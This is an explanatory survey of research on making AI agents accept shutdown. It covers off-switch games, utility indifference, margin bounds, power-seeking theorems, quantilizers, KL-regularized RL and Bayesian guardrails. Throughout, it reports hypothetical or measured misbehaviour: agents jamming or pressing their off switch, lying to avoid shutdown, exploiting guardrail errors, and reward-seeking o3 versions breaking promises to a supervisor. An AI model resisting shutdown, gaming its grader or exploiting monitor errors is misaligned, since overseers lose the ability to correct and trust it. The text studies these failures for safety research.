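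Calibration works for the cleaning robot. If its estimate falls from 95% to the correct 70%, it waits for the owner who errs 10% of the time, and the owner's average payoff rises from 4 to 6. Any estimate between 10% and 90% has the same effect, so the calibration needn't be perfect. Below 10%, the robot switches itself off.

Benavoli and colleagues found that rough calculations can be good enough. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The robot deferred in some cases if it kept some measure of uncertainty, but never if it kept only its single best estimate. When it did keep a measure of uncertainty, its choices were similar whether the approximation took little computation or a lot. But every version of the robot started with the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely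 in real applications.

However, a calibrated robot won't always defer. If the cleaning robot is right 98% of the time, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting for the same owner is worth 8.8, so a calibrated robot acts. Designers could make it less confident than it should be, but the owner would then lose an average of 0.8 each time it waited. A robot may also find other evidence. If it could learn from the owner's email whether the papers matter, deciding for itself would be worth 7 and waiting would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

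Calibration could even repair Carey's faulty robot. Carey's robots assume that humans give a random order less than 1% of the time. If the robot gave a 10% probability to its formula having the wrong sign, an order to shut down would raise the probability that the sign was wrong and θ was 1 from 5% to at least 84%, and the robot would obey.

But the robot can doubt the sign only if its designers included that possibility. Carey argues that they would have to include everything else that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Real systems will need shortcuts, and a shutdown order can't correct an error if the shortcuts have ruled out the possibility of that error.

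## Accepting shutdown because it outranks every other goal

A designer can also make accepting shutdown worth more to the agent than anything it could gain from its task. The agent then defers as long as its errors are small compared with what it would lose, by its own objective, if it disobeyed. Overconfidence can't remove this kind of deference, because it doesn't depend on how sure the agent is of its plan.

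### Five requirements and one payoff

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for the objective of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
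4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once before the programmers decide whether to press its shutdown button and once after. The agent is scored on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and gets a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will sacrifice some of its total score to stop people from pressing the button if the score for shutting down is too low, and to make them press it if that score is too high.

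Suppose a robot earns 10 points by finishing its work, and staff press the shutdown button half the time. The robot can jam the button, in which case it loses 0.02 points, or press the button itself.

| Payoff for shutting down | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of jamming it | Value of pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.95 | 9.98 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 10.1 | 10.05 | 9.98 | 10.10 |

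With a payoff of 9.9 the robot jams the button, and with 10.1 it presses it.

Some researchers would deliberately set the payoff for shutdown high. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this less serious, and notes that an AI with access to its own off-button will simply push it. The AI also has to do some useful work before it reaches the button, which is hard to arrange if shutdown is its primary goal.

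### Utility indifference

The middle row of the table is an example of utility indifference, in which the agent values shutdown and continuation equally. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI guarded by a person holding a detonator. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues make the agent in their model indifferent by setting the shutdown payoff equal to the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button.

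The balance leaves almost no room for error. An agent's margin is the least value it loses, by its own objective, when it violates a safety property. At a payoff of exactly 10, the robot's margin against jamming the button is 0.02, which is just the effort of jamming it. If jamming took no effort, that margin would be zero. The margin against pressing the button is zero, so even a perfect optimizer might press it.

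Planning error can also give the robot a reason to press the button, even when the designers have calculated the payoff correctly. Suppose the best plan is worth 10, but the robot's search finds only a plan worth 9.9. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.95 and pressing it is worth 10, so the robot presses it. As with VCG payments, the payoff depends on the value of the exact optimum, so an agent that can't find the optimum faces the wrong incentives.

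Indifference also leaves some of the requirements unmet. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one aim that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even if it could modify itself. But Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent may neglect equipment it uses only for shutting down, and may build agents that resist shutdown. A variant called causal indifference fixes both problems by scoring the agent as if the instruction arrived regardless of what it did, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

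### The margin rule

A positive margin limits how often an imperfect agent can misbehave. Suppose that each time the agent violates a safety property, complying would have been worth at least D more to it. If it violates the property with probability P, then replacing every violation with compliance would raise its expected value by at least D × P. An agent within ε of optimal can't improve by more than ε, so D × P ≤ ε, and therefore

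P ≤ ε/D.

If a robot loses at least 5 points by ignoring a stop order and its planning error is 0.1 points, it ignores at most 2% of stop orders. If the loss could be as small as 0.02 points, the same planning error gives a bound of 500%, which rules nothing out.

Errors in the agent's objective also weaken the bound. If the agent can misjudge each outcome's value by up to ε′, the bound becomes (ε + 2ε′)/D, where ε is measured by the agent's mistaken objective.

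Designers can lower this bound by reducing the errors or by widening the margin. Multiplying the whole objective by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors by ten as well. To make the margin larger relative to the errors, designers have to give safety more weight relative to the task.

### Five scores in order of rank

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi applies this reasoning to an off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in the table are one set that meets the conditions of the single-decision theorem.

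| Score | What it measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 12 |
| Switch access | Penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 10 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Caution | Penalty for side effects on a list of other goals, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 | 4 |
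| Task | Usefulness to the human, between −B and B, with B = 1 here | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The weights guarantee that no gain on the lower scores can pay for a violation higher up:

- An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 2 × 12 = 24 points for deference. At worst it loses 12 for truthfulness, 4 for caution and 2 for the task, which leaves a margin of 6.
- Replacing a lie with the truth gains 12 and loses at most 4 + 2, for a margin of 6.
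- Removing a side effect gains 4 and loses at most 2, for a margin of 2.

Switch access needs no margin of its own in this game, because an assistant that waits leaves the switch alone.

Nayebi's theorem for a single decision adds up the bounds for the three kinds of violation:

P ≤ (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2) × (planning error + 4 × model error).

Model error is the largest possible difference between the learned and intended total scores. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of any violation is at most 0.83 × 0.05, or about 4.2%. By the margin rule, the factor of 4 can be reduced to 2, which lowers the bound to 2.5%.

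The caution margin contributes most of this bound and is also the easiest to lose. A margin of 2 assumes that every side effect incurs the full penalty of −1. If the mildest penalty were −0.1, removing a side effect might gain only 0.4 points and lose 2, making the margin negative. The caution weight would then have to rise above 20, and the weights ranked above it would have to rise too. Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to multiples of a fixed step so that no side effect has too small a penalty.

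With these weights, the overconfident cleaning robot waits, because its deference score doesn't depend on how sure it is that the papers are rubbish or how often their owner makes mistakes. For the same reason, Nayebi's assistant always waits in games like the one where Garber and colleagues' assistant ran code without asking.

Waiting for approval can still lead to bad results. In Nayebi's example, a human approves everything, including an assistant's action worth −2 when switching off is worth −1. The assistant defers perfectly but does harm every time. To guarantee that people benefit, the theorem also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions that the human orders shutdown when needed and that shutdown is harmless on average.

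Soares and colleagues objected to a simpler design that adds penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for methods the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Large weights don't solve this problem. A misleading statement that is literally true doesn't lower the truthfulness score, so Nayebi relies on the caution score to discourage it when it would lead to something irreversible. If the statement doesn't lower the caution score either, the margin against it is zero, whatever the weights. In the theorem, such a gap counts as model error, which has to be small for every possible history, not just on average over the training data.

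### More than one decision

Nayebi also gives a theorem for T rounds with a discount factor γ, but its conditions are so strict that it covers almost no agent that plans ahead. In the February 2026 version, each margin must exceed

2B_max × γ/(1−γ),

where B_max is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. No round can score more than this. The condition is there because changing one decision might change every later round, each by as much as 2B_max.

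No weights satisfy this condition unless γ is below 1/11. To see why, let m be the smallest of the three margins.

1. The caution margin is always smaller than the caution weight, so the caution weight exceeds m. Truthfulness and switch access rank higher, so their weights exceed m too.
2. The deference margin is twice the deference weight, minus twice the truthfulness weight, minus the caution weight, minus a further amount for the task. For this to be at least m, twice the deference weight must exceed m + 2m + m, so the deference weight exceeds 2m.
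3. B_max therefore exceeds 5m. The condition requires m to be greater than 10m × γ/(1−γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/11.

With the weights in the table, B_max is 33 and the smallest margin is 2, so γ must be below 1/34, whereas the hospital robot's discount factor was 0.9. An agent with γ below 1/11 values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one.

An appendix to an earlier version of Nayebi's paper puts the limit on the discount factor γ at 1/3 when every side effect incurs the full penalty. But it adjusts one weight at a time, and raising any weight also raises B_max, which makes the condition harder to meet for the other margins. For higher discount factors, the appendix recommends capping the rewards (reward clipping). Capping the total score doesn't help once γ reaches 1/2, because no margin can be more than twice the cap and the allowance for later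 rounds is then at least that large.

The condition reflects a real danger as well as a cautious proof. The assistant earns 12 points for deference in each round it waits. If those points stop at shutdown, as the definitions suggest, an assistant with γ = 0.9 and a long future would lose 12 × 0.9/0.1 = 108 points by being switched off. It would lose at most 12 + 4 + 2 = 18 points by telling a lie that prevented the shutdown, so it would lie to keep earning points for deference.

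Even when the margins are wide enough, the bound on violations grows roughly as γ^(−(T−1)), because the theorem measures planning error from the start of the game, where later violations are heavily discounted and so count as small errors. With the weights in the table, γ = 1/50 and errors of 0.01, the bound is about 10% for one round and over 500% for two.

The theorem's guarantee of benefit to people has a separate problem because it requires g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task score in any round without a violation and B is the highest task score possible. Since g can't exceed B, the two must be equal, so every such round must go as well as possible and the permitted error is zero.

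All three problems look repairable:

- **The margins.** The proof could compare a violation with complying now and in every later round, and the designers could award full safety scores after shutdown. Later rounds would then differ only in the task score, so each margin would need to exceed just 2Bγ/(1−γ) times the task weight. At γ = 0.9, lowering the task weight from 1 to 0.1 makes this threshold 1.8, and the margins become 7.8, 7.8 and 3.8. The assistant must be able to earn full safety scores in every situation.
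- **The growth over time.** If the planning error is small in every situation the assistant might reach, the bounds for each round simply add up. With a planning error of 0.01 and an exact objective, the repaired margins give about 0.8% per round, or 8% over ten rounds.
- **The benefit to people.** The theorem subtracts B because shutdown might be worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the original off-switch game, the condition becomes g ≥ 0.

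Awarding full safety scores after shutdown is similar to utility indifference, since both balance the value of shutdown against the value of continuing. But with full safety scores, a mistake in the balance would not change what the assistant does unless it exceeded a margin.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the assistant. No program can decide, for every possible rewritten agent, whether it will ever violate the safety conditions. Nayebi proposes checking an agent over a fixed number of steps by running it many times and estimating how often it fails. The earlier version accepts an agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below 25%, so an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs would pass.

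### Keeping options open without optimizing

An agent can avoid shutdown by default, so getting it to accept shutdown may require careful design. Earlier work by Turner and others showed that, for most reward functions, optimal policies stay alive and keep their options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency doesn't depend on optimality, so a less than optimal agent is not necessarily safer.

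They use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, there are six possible orders. The ghost is worth the most in two of them and a piece of fruit in the other four, so an optimal player survives in four cases out of six.

The same counting works for any decision rule that is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, and no two of those death settings produce the same rearrangement, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour survival as favour death. The rule doesn't have to maximize anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the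 ghost only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that goes to the ghost whatever its settings, because that rule isn't retargetable.

If an optimizer can end in one shutdown state or 99 other states, at least 99 times as many arrangements of its goals favour the other states as favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this matters more as AI improves, because people can direct a useful general system to many different tasks. They speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

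The weakness of this argument is that it counts settings without weighting them by how likely they are. A designer who makes deference outrank everything else is deliberately picking one of the rare exceptions, not shuffling points among outcomes. The theorem also applies to a player that chooses among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random. That player survives two times in three only because two of the outcomes involve surviving, so it would be odd to say that it seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli note that a trained system may not pursue the reward function used to train it, so counting reward functions may be a poor guide to the goals it ends up with.

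The result therefore doesn't undermine a design whose errors stay well within its margins. It is more worrying if training produces a goal that nobody chose, since few of the possible goals favour shutdown. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so counting the goals that favour shutdown can't tell us how likely training is to produce one.

### When the surroundings change

An agent that accepts shutdown during testing must also accept it in use, where its environment will be slightly different. Gunter and colleagues' stability theorem for near-optimal agents assumes that any policy that takes too long to shut down falls more than ε short of optimal. A small enough change to the environment reduces this gap by at most half, so the guarantee still covers policies within ε/2 of optimal.

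No margin in the original problem protects against a policy entering a state that only resembles shutdown, because that state didn't exist there.

Gunter and colleagues consider near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, and expect the theorem to be more useful in constrained settings such as chess. They therefore prove a second result for fixed policies that needn't be optimal or have a known reward function. It covers language models, which they represent as policies that choose the next piece of text based on a numerical encoding of the text so far. They measure safety as the probability that the model eventually reaches a shutdown state. If the model's output changes only gradually with its input, a small change in the inputs can lower this probability by only a limited amount. That limit depends on how quickly the model's behaviour settled in the original setting.

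| Policy | Effect of a small change in surroundings |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal, doesn't play dead | Still shuts down, at most slightly later |
| Near-optimal, plays dead | May never shut down |
| Fixed, with outputs that change gradually | Probability of shutting down falls by a limited amount |

Neither result helps make an agent safe in the first place. The first also assumes that the agent is close to optimal for a known reward function, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one it was trained on. The definition of safety is weaker than corrigibility. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the people deciding whether to shut it down, and still count as safe if it shut down later.

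## Why a small average error can still produce large violations

A safety margin protects people only if the agent's errors are small in every situation it could reach, but training mostly makes errors small on average. This difference matters much more for an optimizer than for an agent that chooses at random, because an optimizer picks the option with the highest score, and an option can score highest because of an error in its score.

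### Learned rewards

Suppose a hospital trains a model to score delivery routes, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a route good. There are 1,000 routes, with true values from 0 to 10. The model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the other, which goes through an isolation ward, a score of 11 when its true value is 0. The average error over all routes is only 0.011. A robot that picked routes at random would enter the ward once in a thousand trips on average, but one that picks the highest-scoring route enters it on every trip, losing 10 points each time compared with the best route.

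A low average error does limit the loss, but the limit depends on how rare the relevant situations are. If situation x comes up in testing with probability D(x) and the average error is ε, the error at x is at most ε/D(x), since anything larger would push the average above ε by itself. An optimizer goes wrong by overrating its choice or underrating the best option, so

loss ≤ ε/d,

where d is the probability of the rarer of those two options. For the hospital's model the bound is 0.011/0.001 = 11 points. Keeping the loss below 0.1 would take an average error of 0.0001 with 1,000 equally likely routes, and of 0.0000001 with a million. If a situation never comes up in testing, d is zero and no average error above zero is low enough.

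An agent's own behaviour can keep it away from the situations that would expose its mistake. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model agents that cannot represent the truth and settle on whichever belief best fits the data their own actions generate. An assistant that can't distinguish approval from accuracy flatters its users and takes their approval as confirmation of its belief.

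In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict a test of an agent's values must be to exclude the worst outcome. They call the agent's values catastrophic if optimizing them hard enough always drives human value to its minimum. If the world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, catastrophic values can pass any test that tolerates a mistake about a single state. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be slightly looser, because catastrophic values would have to be wrong about all of those states as well.

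In one example, an agent sets two switches for two trains at a railway junction. Sending both trains straight on is worth 0.9 to people. Turning one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. The agent's values match these except that it values the crash at 1. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and misvaluing one of them this way would be enough to cause a crash.

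The harm from the mistake depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Cross and colleagues describe one optimizer that starts with a probability for each state x, multiplies it by e^(k·g(x)), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here g(x) is the agent's value for x, and k is its optimizing power. Suppose the initial probabilities are 30% for the best setting, 30% for the next, just under 40% for the third and 0.01% for the crash.

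| Optimizing power k | Probability of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 4.7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.11 |

A team that stopped testing at k = 10 would have seen nothing but improvement.

If the states form a continuum, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out catastrophic values. However small and rare the errors it allows, adding a very thin spike to the human values at the worst state can produce catastrophic values that pass. Cross and colleagues also consider agents that care about everything people care about but make different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

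These theorems prove that catastrophic values exist, but they don't show that training is likely to find them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the spike is not a natural function and that machine learning tends to favour simple ones. Some errors may even be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes judging reward models by how harmful their ranking mistakes are, not only by how many they make. Still, an average error rate alone cannot show that a learned reward is safe to use with an optimizer that searches widely.

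### Sampling from the best of what people do

Another approach is to optimize less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, designed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as an error-tolerant alternative to maximizing. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution P over actions, such as how often careful human staff take each action. It ranks these actions by its own score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random.

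The safety bound follows from the definition. In the version that Turner and Tadepalli give, an action x that clears the cutoff gets probability P(x)/q, an action on the cutoff gets no more than that, and the rest get zero. So for any set H of harmful actions,

Q(H) ≤ P(H)/q,

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. If the staff would do something harmful one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, and it doesn't matter how wrong the scores are. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it.

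At the railway junction, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a crash 1% of the time and otherwise picks the best setting, for an average value of 0.89. This is higher than in any row of the table, although the quantilizer's values contain the same mistake.

Quantilizing limits what an agent can achieve, since one restricted to the best 1% of human behaviour (q = 0.01) can't do much that people don't already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes conservative optimization in general as unlikely to be worthwhile because it restricts planning everywhere. The designers must also apply q to whole plans, because an agent that quantilized each of three successive decisions at 0.01 could make a harmful sequence a million times likelier than it is in human behaviour.

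The bound is exact for an exact P, but nobody has one. Suppose the agent uses an estimate that is within 0.001 of P in total variation, which means that the two never differ by more than 0.001 on the probability of any event. An event of true probability one in a million might then have an estimated probability of 0.001001, and the bound becomes

(0.000001 + 0.001)/0.01 ≈ 0.1.

An error of a tenth of a percentage point has weakened the guarantee a thousandfold. The harm only gets this large if the misplaced probability falls on harmful actions that also score in the top 1%, but the quantilizer samples its actions from that top 1%. Keeping the bound near 0.0002 would require an estimate accurate to one in a million.

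A proportional error would do much less damage. If the estimate never gave any action more than twice its true probability, the bound would only double. But the ratio of estimated to true probability is hard to learn for actions so rare that the training data may contain none of them.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models have commonly used a related method. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalizing divergence from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

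KL(π‖β) = E[log(π(x)/β(x))],

where π is the agent's policy, β is the base policy and the average is over what the agent does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its trusted distribution by log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

An agent with a budget of b nats can make an event certain only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least e^(−b). This minimum is about one in 22,000 for 10 nats and one in 485 million for 20. If the base policy never does something, no finite budget allows the agent to do it. This limit would be a strong guarantee if the base policy were a trusted person.

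*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the base policy is a prediction of a person's behavior rather than the person's actual policy. Suppose a person never deletes a certain database, but an imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes deletes the database and the person never does.

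The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this leftover probability. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that models the person the way AIXI models its environment, giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

1. Take each hypothesis and alter it so that it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. After that event, it predicts that the person will do whatever earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
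2. The data can't count against the altered hypotheses, because they have made the same predictions as the originals so far.
3. The alteration makes each program only slightly longer. It has to describe the event and the reward and include a search for good plans. If this takes n bits, the altered hypotheses together hold at least about 2^(−n) of the total weight.
4. Once the event happens, the agent can therefore switch to maximizing reward at a cost of about 0.7n nats. If n were 100, that would be 69 nats, and the agent would pay it only once, however long it went on.

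This argument does not depend on the person's actual character, and more data barely helps. More data uses up the simplest unprecedented events, but new ones keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Limiting total variation would be worse, even with a perfect copy of the person. A limit of 0.01 would let the agent move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring behaviour, even if the person would never behave that way.

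The theorem matters for safety only if achieving near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is capable of it. It also concerns a predictor that no computer can run. But the problem arises because the predictor assigns some probability to many different outcomes in situations it hasn't seen, and a better approximation of ideal Bayesian reasoning would do the same.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate program judged the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The base model also served as the base policy, and the agent's design kept its total divergence from that policy within a fixed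 budget per conversation. Cohen and colleagues report three agents with a budget of 20 nats and three with a budget of 10. They discarded a fourth 10-nat agent because it had learned too little.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

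GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents produced empty lines about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents produced them more often. A limit on average divergence per token would therefore be misleading, because an agent can use its whole budget early on a change that lasts.

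Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the agents strayed further from human behaviour than their 10-nat budget suggests. Cohen and colleagues are guessing about the data, though, and internet text may contain more broken transcripts than they suppose. The experiment does show that a modest budget is enough to redirect a base model into a simple pattern that it would rarely produce by itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest this helps explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that optimizing a proxy reward too far lowers the real one. The outcome here was only bad teaching, and the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general.

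### Taking the most cautious plausible view

Both problems come from giving a harmful action more probability than the trusted person would. An imitator that only underestimates these probabilities avoids them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help.

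Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses describe what an administrator does with an old file.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive it | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Leave it | 10% | 28% | 15% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Delete it | 0% | 2% | 5% | 2.3% | 0% |

If A is correct, the administrator never deletes old files. An agent constrained to stay close to the average probabilities could delete them all with a budget of 3.8 nats. An agent constrained to stay close to the lowest probabilities can't delete any, whatever its budget, but it asks for help 20% of the time.

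As long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. For the same reason, the quantilizer's bound returns to one in 10,000 if it samples from such an imitator.

A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the true hypothesis remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Requests for help become rarer because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. The total number of requests may keep growing, but at most in proportion to T^(2/3) over T steps.

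Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models could approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. The guarantee no longer holds if an approximation omits the true hypothesis.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. Suppose three theories of the world have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 0.1%, 1% and 20%, respectively. The average prediction is 2.4%, so a guardrail that uses the average and has a 5% threshold would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory would block it. Under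 the same condition on α, with probability at least 1 − δ, that theory's estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

This condition can be strict. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With α that close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often.

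A large α also produced a misleading average. The guardrail's estimates exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimates were usually too low.

Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem because a neural network would have to estimate these bounds, and the agent might learn to find the network's mistakes. This would be the same problem as with the 1,000 routes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that proposes ordinary plans will almost never propose one that is wrongly passed, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan the guardrail allows may find one every time.

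### What training produces

The agents discussed so far have roughly the right objective. Training can also produce an agent with a different objective that agrees with the intended one throughout the training data, so its measured error is zero in every case tested. For example, an agent whose objective is to get its grader's approval behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

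Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader wants one thing and that users or the developer want the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If both copies do what they believe the grader wants, the model is seeking reward. As a check, they trained models to please a particular party, and the method identified that party in most cases.

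They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions sided more with the grader. The versions differed little in how they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

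| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late version only while it believed that graders reward honesty would have found it more honest than the early one.

The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests but smaller and less certain in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the increase.

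A trait can spread in training even if the reward never targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and found that its estimates closely tracked the changes in language models they trained. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z measures the trait in each attempt at a task, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, w̄ is the average weight and Cov is the covariance. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training reweights attempts in proportion to their success, the share that involve the grader rises to 11.8% after one round. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty.

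Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. One of these pressures may come from the usual remedy for an objective that matches the intended one only on the training data, which is to make the data more varied. Varied data can favor reward-seeking because working out what the grader rewards can increase reward in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it starts out very rare.

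## Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A reinforcement learning agent can learn to avoid being shut down because interrupted attempts earn less. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so going out earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

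The proposed remedy is a learning rule that interruptions can't bias. It covers only one part of corrigibility, that the agent should neither prevent interruptions nor seek them.

In their definition, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's action with one the operators have chosen, as if the agent had decided to stop by itself. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (the agent's own policy).

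Here I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, such as when someone has pressed the button, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys. The agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 during training while the agent's own policy still becomes optimal, in the limit, for the task without interruptions, so that it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

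### Two update rules in a corridor

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, they move its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

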